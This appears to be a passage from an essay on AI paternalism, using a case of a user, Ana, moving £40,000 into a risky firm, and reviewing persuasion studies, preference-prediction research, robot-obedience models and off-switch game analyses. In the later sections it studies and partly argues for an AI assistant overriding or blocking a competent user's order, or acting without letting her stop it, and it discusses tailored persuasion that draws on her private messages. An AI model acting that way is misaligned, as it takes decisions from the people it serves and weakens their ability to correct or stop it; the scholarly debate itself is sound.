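Ordinary nudges treat everyone alike and often reach the wrong people. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) proposes AI-powered "choice engines" that would tailor their help to each person. A laptop buyer might tell the engine that she can spend $1,200 and needs eight hours of battery life, and it would recommend a few models. Someone choosing a pension could get a default that suited her age, income and family.

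Sunstein gives several reasons for tailoring. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people who have them. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A label can therefore improve the average diet while making many people worse off, by upsetting those it fails to help and changing the habits of those who had no problem. An engine that could identify these people could leave most of them alone.

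He also wants choice engines to reduce "internalities", the costs people impose on their future selves. A car that costs $800 more today might save its owner $8,000 in fuel over ten years, but buyers give too much weight to today's price. An engine could point out the savings to a buyer who had overlooked them and still show her the cheaper car.

Choice engines could be more or less forceful. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure you want to?" prompt or require several clicks before someone could pick a pension with high fees. A highly paternalistic one would allow only the plan it rated best. Sunstein favours a high degree of freedom, because people care about different things.

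He acknowledges that an engine could have biases of its own, or that its owner could use it to exploit the customer's biases. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) adds that illiberal AI already exists and that people need legal protection from deceptive or manipulative engines. If Ana's bank supplied the engine, a recommendation of the bank's most profitable fund could look exactly like honest advice.

### Nudges that adjust to the person

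The legal scholar Karen Yeung raised a deeper worry about personalised steering well before Sunstein proposed choice engines. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps navigation. A speed hump slows every vehicle alike, including ambulances. Google Maps tracks each car and the traffic around it, and if a driver ignores a suggested turn, it suggests a new route. Yeung calls such continuously updated, personal steering a hypernudge.

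Yeung describes hypernudges as unobtrusive and highly potent. A customer who sees only her own version of a screen can't easily tell what the system has rearranged. Hypernudges are also harder to resist than fixed nudges, because each refusal gives the system new information. If Ana ignores a chart of the firm's losses tonight, the assistant could try a story about a retired teacher who lost everything, and keep whichever works better. One system can do this to millions of people at once. Yeung doubts that telling users about hypernudges and asking for their consent solves the problem.

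Sunstein draws the opposite lesson from the same example. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he writes that he and Thaler like GPS devices a lot and want their equivalents in many areas of life. The disagreement is partly about who sets the destination. A driver enters her own destination and can tell whether she has arrived. If Ana had told the assistant to get her a deposit for a flat by spring, rerouting her money would be much like rerouting a car. But in the fourth version she has chosen the gamble herself, so an assistant that steers her towards a savings account is changing the destination.

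Yeung's examples are mostly search results, recommendations and maps. An assistant can also argue with its user, and there is now good evidence of how persuasive an AI can be.

### How persuasive AI has become

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

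The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had picked the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, but the AI systems outperformed them by 4.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, and the AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

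The AI's advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information it gave. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

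To test behaviour as well as opinion, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. Ana might also be much harder to persuade than the participants, who had agreed to paid conversations with strangers and had only a policy opinion or a £1 bonus at stake, rather than £40,000.

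Persuasion could still harm her even though its effect fades, because the assistant only has to change her mind for one evening. But the fading weakens any claim that the assistant has helped her find out what she really wants. If she agreed tonight to keep her savings in the bank but wanted to gamble again by spring, her agreement would be better evidence of the assistant's skill at persuasion than of her considered values.

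### When an open option is open only on paper

Ana can still press the button, however persuasive the assistant is. Libertarian paternalism relies heavily on this kind of freedom, but people often don't use it. Yeung notes that someone using a search engine is theoretically free to read hundreds of thousands of results but will probably look at only the first page or two.

Sunstein and Thaler give a more striking example from car insurance. New Jersey's default policy was cheaper and gave drivers no right to sue, while Pennsylvania's cost more and included a full right to sue. Drivers in either state could switch. About 20% of New Jersey drivers acquired the full right, and 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. If drivers in the two states wanted much the same thing, the default determined the choice of roughly 55% of them.

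Those drivers may still have had a real choice. Some may not have cared, and a default does little harm to someone who is happy either way. But a driver who would have wanted the right to sue, and never noticed the form, had the legal option without a real chance to use it.

An option is open in practice if the person knows about it and can take it with little time and effort compared with what is at stake. One extra tap is trivial when Ana is moving £40,000, but a 14-minute debate she must finish before the button appears is not. The assistant also has to let her refusal stand, because if it returns every ten minutes with a better argument, she can keep refusing only until she gets tired.

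A company could test whether its opt-out works by randomly showing half its customers a plain form and the other half the steered version. It could then ask those who kept the steered version's default whether they knew they could change it and what they had wanted. If many had wanted something else, their freedom to choose it would be a poor defence of the steering.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes how an opt-out might weaken over many years. An engine could be right so often that overriding it felt like pride, and people who always accepted its advice would lose practice at judging for themselves. The essay cites a study in which high-school students scored 48% higher on practice work with ChatGPT's help and 17% lower on exams without it. The study is weak evidence about choice, because schoolwork is not much like deciding what to do with one's savings, but it does show that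 help can improve a result without improving the person's ability.

### Whether there is an inner chooser

The phrase "as judged by themselves" assumes that people have a judgement for the designer to consult. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that they always do. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argue that many behavioural economists picture a rational person trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, correcting for bad information, poor attention and weak self-control would reveal what that person truly prefers.

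Suppose a customer takes whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might want the cake more when it is in front of him. He would not be making an error, so correcting his errors would not show whether he "really" prefers cake or fruit.

Sunstein's standard works best when people already have a clear preference that a nudge helps them satisfy, or a self-control problem they want to overcome. He accepts that it gives no single answer when people would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge shapes what they come to prefer, much as an assistant could cause Ana's later approval of a block. In such cases, he suggests studying people's welfare directly, or looking at what informed people actively choose.

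Cosmos Institute raises a similar objection against choice engines. An engine is supposed to recommend what someone would choose if she were informed and free of bias, but the engine decides what counts as a bias. If it treats Ana's taste for risk as an error, it will infer that the "real" Ana is cautious and treat steering her towards bonds as helping her.

More data would not settle this. A complete record of Ana's spending might show that she takes risks on Fridays and saves on Mondays, but not which day's choices were the mistake.

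Sugden's objection is weakest when a person's preference stays the same however the options are presented. But if Ana's wish to gamble is that stable and she knows the facts, then under Sunstein's own standard the assistant should help her gamble. If her wish changes with the layout of the screen, the standard may not settle what the assistant should do. Either way, the standard offers little support for steering her away from gambling.

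### What a planner would have to know

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that even if people do have true preferences, planners know too little to serve them. They say a planner would need to find out, among other things, how strong a person's bias is, what she already does to control it, and how it interacts with her other biases.

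Biases can offset each other, so correcting only one may move a person further from the choice they would make without bias. Suppose Ana would invest £10,000 in shares if she had no biases. Excessive fear of losses lowers the figure by £6,000 and excessive optimism raises it by £5,000, so she invests £9,000. If an assistant corrects only her optimism, she will invest £4,000, which is further from her unbiased choice than before.

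Rizzo and Whitman wrote mainly about governments, which know little about any one citizen. An assistant that has read Ana's messages for a year knows much more about her, so some of their objections may not apply to it.

| What the planner needs to know | Whether more data about Ana would help |
|---|---|
| How she differs from the average customer | Yes, and this is the strongest argument for choice engines |
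| How strong her bias is | Partly, but someone still has to decide which of her choices show a bias |
| What she already does to control it | Partly: the assistant may see a savings account that she has made hard to reach, but not a promise to her sister |
| How her biases interact | Perhaps, if it experiments on her |
| How she will react to steering over the years | Only after it has steered her for years |
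| What she truly prefers | Not if her preference depends on how someone asks |

In the last row, their objection overlaps with Sugden's. Even if a system accurately predicted all of Ana's choices, its predictions would not show what would be better for her by her own standards. Sunstein reports a version of this point from his critics, among whom he names Rizzo: someone who keeps eating brownies may have a problem with self-control, or may just like brownies.

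Better data can also make the assistant's position worse, because the information it needs to tailor its help to Ana would also let it find the argument she is least able to resist.

### Three designs for an informed Ana

Suppose the company is considering three designs for customers like Ana in the fourth version. All three leave the transfer available, so none overrides the customer.

| | Safer fund listed first | 24-hour delay she can waive | Tailored argument |
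|---|---|---|---|
| What Ana sees | A regulated fund above the firm she named | A notice that the money will go tomorrow, with a "send now" button | Several long messages drawing on a year of her correspondence |
| What she must do to go ahead | Pick the second item | Press the button | Read or ignore the messages, then confirm |
| Likely effect on her choice | Small | Small, unless she has doubts | Possibly large |
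| Main danger | She picks the wrong item by accident | The company makes the button hard to find | She gives in to pressure or to false claims |

Ana named a firm and did not ask for a list of options, so the assistant can't justify listing the safer fund first on the grounds that, as in the cafeteria, some order is unavoidable. It would be creating the list in order to steer her. If she had asked where to put £40,000, the assistant would have needed an order, and starting with the lowest risk would be reasonable as long as the screen showed that the list was sorted by risk. The bank's commission from a fund should not be a reason to list it first.

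Ana can end this delay herself, unlike the overnight hold in the earlier versions. If she decides she doesn't need more time, she loses only a second. The weakness is that people who would benefit from waiting may be the quickest to skip it. Suppose that 10 in every 100 such customers would change their minds after a night's sleep, and that 8 of those 10 press "send now". The delay then helps two people and requires a single tap from most of the other 98. That is still worthwhile, but the company might be tempted to help the other eight by hiding the button, which would make the delay a real obstacle for everyone.

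The tailored argument is the hardest to judge. Mill held that we may reason with a person or try to persuade him for his own good, but may never compel him for that reason. By his test, the assistant may argue with Ana as much as it likes. But Mill was thinking of human persuaders, who took time to compose their thoughts and had limited knowledge of their listener. Suppose the assistant knows that Ana's father lost his pension and that she still dreams about it. It could mention her father in every message without saying anything false or telling her anything new.

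The company could limit the assistant to one message of about 50 words, roughly the length the debaters used, containing only facts Ana can check and no mention of her father. The assistant would say that it expects a loss, explain why, and offer to discuss the investment further. If she says no, it should drop the subject. This gives up most of the AI's advantage as a persuader, but Ana would still hear its strongest reason.

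Ana is well informed, so the short message and the waivable delay are about as much steering as the company could justify. They would help a customer who was less certain than she sounded. The delay is only there to check that the customer is sure, and Ana confirms that she is if she reads the message and presses "send now".

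## Whether the machine knows better, and what its mistakes cost

In all four versions of the savings case, the assistant predicts that Ana will lose most of her money. Under the tests of ignorance, competence and consent, that prediction counted for little once she had heard it. But an AI system could have studied thousands of failed firms and read everything Ana has written in the past year. If it is right more often than she is, it might seem to deserve more say than a friend or a bank clerk would.

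### Facts, means and ends

An assistant could know more facts than Ana, such as how often firms like this one fail. It could know better than she does how to achieve her goals. Or, like a strong paternalist, it could claim to know better what her goals should be.

Anyone with the records can check the assistant's claims about facts. If it gave 1,000 firms an 80% chance of failing and about 800 failed, its forecasts deserve trust. Claims about means are harder to check because they depend on whether the assistant is right about what Ana wants. If she wants the money for a flat next spring, someone can check then whether she has the deposit. But if she wants the excitement of the bet much more than the flat, the deposit is the wrong thing to measure. And if the assistant says she ought to want the flat, no measurement can test that claim, because it is the assistant's opinion against hers.

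The assistant's advantage over Ana is probably largest in knowledge of facts, which is also the easiest kind of knowledge to share. Once it has told her the failure rate, she knows it too. So a case for overriding an informed user has to depend on the assistant knowing her better than she knows herself.

### Mill on who knows best

In chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, Mill writes that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not apply to the person in question. He concludes that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

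Mill's argument is comparative, so it holds even when people make bad choices, as long as outsiders would make worse ones. He also allowed exceptions, writing in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that people are not reliable judges when they try to decide irrevocably what will be good for them in the distant future.

An assistant with a year of Ana's messages is hardly an outsider in Mill's sense. His argument applies to it only if its apparent knowledge of Ana consists mostly of presumptions about people in general, and researchers have recently found ways to measure whether it does.

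### How well people predict their own feelings

People make large mistakes about themselves. In *Immune Neglect*, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing tenure, a permanent university post. The professors expected that being denied tenure would hurt for years. But former assistant professors at their university who had been denied tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had received it.

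In a later experiment, *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date. Some read the man's profile and saw his photograph. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's predictions were about half as far off, although most of the women thought the profile would be the better guide.

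*Accuracy and Artifact* (Linda Levine and colleagues, 2012) argues that researchers' questions exaggerate such errors. People forecast how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general, when the event may not be on their minds. When Levine and colleagues asked about the event both times, the overestimation largely disappeared. Gilbert and his co-author Timothy Wilson dispute this, so the size of the error remains uncertain.

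Both of Gilbert's studies took people's own later reports as the correct answer. They show that a person can forecast her own eventual verdict badly, but not that anyone else is a better judge of it. The speed-dating result is also a reason for the assistant to share what it knows, because the women who forecast best had received a useful piece of information and made the forecast themselves. An assistant could tell Ana how people who lost their savings felt a year later, and she could use that to make her own forecast.

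### Relatives who choose for patients

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe a review of 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin whom state law would appoint, and several studies found that physicians did worse. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found median agreement of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%.

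Shalowitz and colleagues report that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, which concerns older couples, finds that such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. The evidence is mixed, since the dementia review includes an older study in which surrogates who had discussed the matter were considerably more accurate. If the first two findings are right, the conversations make people more confident without improving their guesses, and a year of chatting with Ana could have the same effect on an assistant.

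Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule based on what most Americans want, with no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, who had known the patient for decades, were right 78.4% of the time.

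Surrogates can score highly without knowing what a particular patient wants. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports that, in imagined stroke scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time overall, and 96% of the time about whether to have a clot-dissolving drug or nothing. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 97.5%. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between -0.02 and 0.18 in the four scenarios.

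Computers have so far predicted patients' preferences about as accurately as human surrogates. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) trained several systems on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) quote its best accuracy as 70.6%, equal to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. They want to train a language model on a patient's own writings, but they have not yet formally tested a detailed prototype.

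All these studies treat the patient's answer to a hypothetical question as the correct one. Earp and colleagues explain why nothing better is available. Doctors cannot ask a patient who is unconscious, and she may die before they can. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she values. Even her earlier answer may have stopped reflecting her wishes before she fell unconscious. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients unexpectedly changed their preferences about end-of-life care.

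### What language models know about one person

Ana can answer questions, so researchers could in principle test an assistant's picture of her more thoroughly. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park and Bernstein, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind, which used simulations of more than 1,000 Americans built from sources that included interviews and survey answers. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

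The 85% figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, not the share of answers the simulation got right. If someone repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks, a simulation that does 85% as well matches 68% of her answers. The figure also doesn't show how much of the success came from knowing the person, because most people give similar answers to many survey questions and a system can score well by guessing what most people say.

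Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, divide each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from it. Suppose people rate their willingness to risk their savings at 30 out of 100 on average, and Ana says 70. A program that answers 30 for everyone will be close for most people but off by 40 points for Ana. To find out whether models do better than such a program, the researchers looked only at the departures, using four public datasets and treating people's own answers as correct.

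The models' predicted departures accounted for 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in the real ones. In all four datasets, assigning everyone the average human answer was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

Some of the remaining variation is noise, because people answer carelessly or change their minds. In one dataset, some people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their departures was stable. Most of this stable part came from particular questions, like a person's unusual fondness for jazz, rather than from a general habit of giving high or low answers. The language model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

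Giving the model more information about a person helped only a little. In the dataset of 18 recent studies, the share of variation the model explained rose from 0.1% with no description of the person to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a full record of earlier survey answers. Newer models did not beat that figure. Training a model on people's earlier answers made the spread of its predictions more like that of human answers, but made it worse at predicting who would give which answer.

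A statistical formula that also used other people's answers to each question explained 9% of the variation in the same dataset. The records therefore held some information about individuals that the language model did not use, and a better system might find more. An assistant would also have Ana's private messages, which could contain information that no survey asks for. But an override happens only when someone's choice differs from what the assistant expects. People with unusual tastes are the most likely to face one, and these models were least informative about them.

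Two other papers suggest similar caution. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would, and found that models often achieved a low average error by staying close to typical scores, though GPT-4 did better for some traits. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' judgements about what people prefer depend on how the question is worded and which model answers it. If an assistant judges Ana to be a cautious saver under one wording and a gambler under another, it has not established which she is.

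The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that systems meant to speak for incapacitated patients face a dilemma. If the patient's messages contain relevant evidence of her wishes, people can read it themselves. If they don't, the system can only produce a plausible answer from what similar people want. The first claim seems too strong, since nobody has time to read ten years of someone's email. A machine could help by searching the email and showing a doctor the few messages that matter, leaving people to judge the evidence.

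### When people learn something about themselves

A machine might still notice something about Ana that she has missed. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded people's computer screens for at least four days and had a language model infer the motives behind what they did. Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from -3 to 3. They found the inferred motives less accurate than another system's factual observations (an average of 1.30 against 1.72) but much more revealing. A participant in a follow-up study said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the conclusions.

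People tend to overrate the accuracy of such statements. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch but told them that each sketch was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5. Zhao and colleagues could guard against this by mixing in motives inferred from a stranger's screen and seeing whether people rejected them.

The system also made errors. It told one man that his evenings cooking with friends were in tension with his research, and implied that this was bad for him. He agreed about the tension but didn't think it was a problem. The system had identified a real pattern in his life, then added a judgment about what he should care about. Another participant found that some statements described only who she had been during spring break, when the recording took place.

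In the successful cases, people recognised the insight after reading it. An assistant that suspects Ana gambles whenever she is lonely can tell her so, and she may find that it is true. If she considers the idea but rejects it, her rating would count as an error under Zhao and colleagues' method.

Almost every study has this limit, because it scores the machine against the person's own reports, so a perfect score would mean that the machine always agreed with her. Such a machine could stand in for someone asleep or unconscious. To show that it knew better than someone who was awake and disagreed, researchers would need another standard, such as what she says after living with the result. An assistant can influence what she says then too, as the case of Ana's manufactured approval showed.

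### A robot that acts on the preferences behind an order

Even if people are the authority on what they want, they can ask for the wrong thing. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a robot that tries to correct such mistakes. In the model, the human and the robot both want the human to do well. Only the human knows her preferences, but the robot can learn about them from her orders. In each round she gives an order, and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else.

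The model describes each action by a list of features and assigns the human a weight for each feature. An action's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. In the earlier scores for Ana's savings, the two features are security and adventure. A cautious Ana might weight security at 2 and adventure at 1, and an adventurous Ana might do the reverse.

| | Security | Adventure | Value to a cautious Ana | Value to an adventurous Ana |
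|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the savings | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Invest them | 3 | 7 | 13 | 17 |

The human sometimes orders the worse action, but less often when more is at stake. The chance that she orders an action is proportional to exp(value/β), where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 5, a cautious Ana orders the right action 73% of the time, because the 5-point gap in value makes it about 2.7 (e) times as likely as the other. If β is 1, she does so more than 99% of the time. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational, and as β grows, her choice becomes closer to random.

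The robot infers Ana's weights from her orders. Suppose it knows that β is 5 and starts out treating her as equally likely to be cautious or adventurous. If her only order is to invest, the robot concludes that she is probably adventurous and obeys. But suppose she has given three earlier orders, in similar situations, to keep her money safe. Each one multiplies the odds that she is cautious by 2.7, bringing them to about 20 to 1. Tonight's order to invest divides them by 2.7, leaving about 7 to 1, or an 88% chance that she is cautious. The robot concludes that tonight's order was probably a slip and keeps the savings where they are.

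Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage as the extra value it expects to produce compared with following the order. Here it is 0.88 × 5 − 0.12 × 5, or about 3.8 points. They prove that a robot that weighs the evidence optimally never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational.

The proof is fairly intuitive. If the human never makes a mistake, every order she gives is the best action under her true weights. The robot can discard any weights that would make one of her orders a mistake, and obeying her is best under all those that remain. If she does make mistakes, the robot eventually learns her weights well enough to recognise her mistakes, and then obeys only the orders that are best for her. If Ana is cautious and β is 5, the robot would end up refusing 27% of her orders in situations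 like this one.

A more error-prone human eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are poorer evidence of it.

### What happens when the robot's model leaves something out

These results assume that the robot has the right list of features. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions and ten features to see what would happen if it didn't. The robot disobeyed more than it should have when its model lacked features the human cared about. The autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that simply followed orders. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, and it still did better than a purely obedient one.

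The asymmetry makes sense because the assistant has to explain every order with the features in its model. Suppose Ana chose the firm because it wants to build wind turbines on the island where she grew up. If the model covers only risk and return, her order looks like an error, and she will look more careless each time the island affects her choice. With too many features, the assistant can usually find some reason for what she asks, so it treats her order as reasonable.

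The robot can sometimes detect the problem. Milli and colleagues had it obey the first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain each one on its own. If the model often couldn't, the robot assumed its model was missing something and kept obeying. This worked better than the ordinary design when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. They conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but should make them err on the side of obedience for now.

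An assistant would often be in this position with a real user. Ahn and colleagues found that language models missed individual differences, any of which could be a reason for an order. People's mistakes also don't follow the tidy pattern in the model. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that the optimal robot can choose wrongly if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. An assistant that thinks Ana is more careless than she is will give her orders too little weight.

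The model also assumes that Ana has fixed preferences and knows what they are. The robot can correct a slip, which is weak paternalism, but it cannot know better than she does what she should want, because the model defines her good by her own weights. Economists such as Sugden doubt that people always have such weights. If Ana has become more adventurous since last year, the robot will at first treat her new orders as mistakes, and will probably notice the change only after refusing her several times.

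### When the robot should ask first

A robot that doubts an order can also ask about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action and does not know whether the human would want it. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she is perfectly rational, she will stop the robot only when the action is bad for her, so letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The case for letting her decide is weaker when she makes mistakes and the robot is confident. For example, an automated car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot will treat adults the same way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it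 will be difficult to correct.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop some of the original assumptions about how people err. They find that the robot should act without asking if the good the human would prevent by wrongly stopping it outweighs the harm she would prevent by rightly stopping it. Suppose an assistant is 80% likely to be right that it should block Ana's transfer, and that blocking it would help her by 10 points if the assistant is right and hurt her by 10 if it is wrong. Acting without asking gains her an average of 6 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). If she would judge the block correctly 70% of the time, asking gains her an average of 5 (0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 10). If she would judge it correctly 90% of the time, asking gains her 7. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, whoever is right more often should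 decide.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues, models a robot and a human who each see things the other cannot. Even if the human is perfectly rational, the best strategy sometimes has the robot act without letting her stop it, because she would be deciding without its information. More communication never makes the pair worse off, but a limited amount can make the robot defer less. For example, an assistant that could send Ana only a one-word alert might do better by acting on what it knew. A conversational assistant can tell her what it knows, so it has much less reason to bypass her.

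### How sure the machine must be

None of these models includes a loss to the person from being overridden. In the work of Milli and colleagues, an action has the same value whether the human ordered it or the robot did it in place of what she ordered. Many people would object to the substitution even when it turned out well. A simple formula shows how much difference that objection makes.

Suppose that overriding Ana benefits her by G if the assistant is right and harms her by H if it is wrong. Either way, losing autonomy harms her by A. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, the expected benefit of overriding her, compared with doing as she asks, is *p*G − (1 − *p*)H − A. This is positive only when *p* is greater than (H + A)/(G + H). The table gives this threshold when G and H are both 10.

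| Cost to autonomy (A) | Overriding is worthwhile only if the assistant's chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 10 or more | No accuracy is enough |

Overriding cannot be worthwhile once A is as large as G, because even a correct override then harms Ana at least as much as it helps her. Leaving A out amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a judgement about what autonomy is worth, though some philosophers deny that autonomy can have a weight of this kind.

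Setting A at zero can give very strange results when the stakes are unequal. Suppose that a correct block leaves Ana 20 points better off and a mistaken one leaves her 5 points worse off. With A at zero, the threshold is 5/25, or 20%, so the assistant could justify a policy of blocking transfers even if it were wrong nearly four times in five. Setting A at 8 raises the threshold to 52%.

Adding A to the earlier robot example also changes the result. The robot expected Ana to gain 3.8 points if it ignored her order to invest, so it would obey if disobedience itself took 4 points from her. If she cares about deciding for herself, a model without A omits something that matters to her, and the simulated robots disobeyed too much when their models had omissions like this.

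The formula also helps explain why a predictor that is right about 70% of the time could be useful in a hospital and still be a poor reason to overrule Ana. An unconscious patient is not making a choice that anyone could override, so A is close to zero. Somebody has to decide for her, and the predictor only has to do better than her relatives. A is no longer close to zero when the patient is awake and refusing.

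A company that used the formula would have to set *p* to the chance that the override serves Ana, which may be lower than the chance that the firm will fail. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the firm will fail, and there is a 70% chance that Ana would then rather not have made the bet. Suppose also that she would be glad she made it if the firm succeeded. Then *p* is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The case for overriding can therefore be weak even when the financial forecast is excellent, if the assistant knows less about Ana than about the firm.

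Overall accuracy is also misleading, because an override happens only when the assistant and the user disagree. Suppose the assistant picks the better of two options 90% of the time, Ana does 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 choices they disagree about 22 times, and the assistant is right in 13.5 of those cases, or about 61%. With G and H at 10, that rate would justify overriding her only if A were below about 2.3.

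Overriding Ana is even harder to justify after warning her. Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of being right before the warning, and the warning persuades half the users who are mistaken and none of the others. Of 100 users like Ana, 40 who are mistaken and 20 who are right would still want to go ahead. The assistant then has a 40/60, or 67%, chance of being right about a user who insists, which is below the 70% threshold for overriding when A is 4. It could justify blocking the transfer if it had no way to warn Ana, but if it warns her and she insists, it should send the money.

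## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Much of the case against overriding Ana has depended on the chance that the assistant is wrong. Suppose it has predicted thousands of people's regrets and been right every time. In the fourth version of the savings case, Ana is informed and competent and wants the gamble. The assistant predicts that by next spring she will wish she had kept her £40,000, and it is certainly right. In the earlier formula, *p* is therefore 1, so overriding her is worthwhile whenever the benefit to her outweighs the harm to her autonomy.

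Nobody has built such a machine, but imagining one helps separate two kinds of objection to the override. Some objections are only about the machine's errors, so they no longer apply if the machine is perfect. Any that still apply are objections to someone else deciding for Ana, however well they do it.

### What certain regret would show

The assistant should start by telling Ana what it knows. If she dismisses the forecast despite the flawless record, she is a little like the man with the iron wings, and Feinberg might allow the assistant to stop her. Her case tests whether knowing better is enough by itself only if she believes the forecast. Suppose she does, and replies that she would rather back this firm and be sorry than spend her life being careful.

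By next spring, Ana will disagree with the decision she makes tonight. On Joel Feinberg's view, which Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, tonight's decision should still stand. Young adults may take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret having done the same. Feinberg holds that their choice stands too, because each person is now the rightful caretaker of her own future interests. Similarly, a debt remains valid even if the borrower later thinks it was unwise to borrow. So for Feinberg, the assistant would have no reason to interfere even if it could predict Ana's regret perfectly.

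Favouring tonight's Ana just because she comes first may seem arbitrary, but favouring next spring's would be equally so, since at sixty she might be glad of a risk that she regretted at thirty. Suppose also, to make the assistant's case as strong as possible, that blocking the transfer would make her whole life go better. Philosophers who think that superior knowledge can be enough to give a right to decide have reasons to let the assistant block it.

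### Arneson on rights that give way

Arneson thinks that Feinberg made the best available case against hard paternalism and that it fails. He notes that any right protects some interests that matter a lot and others that hardly matter. The right not to be robbed covers a spare shirt button as well as a house. The right against paternalism varies in the same way, since a seat-belt law takes away much less of a person's control over her life than a religious government that dictates how she must live. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right when the good at stake is enormous and the interference is slight.

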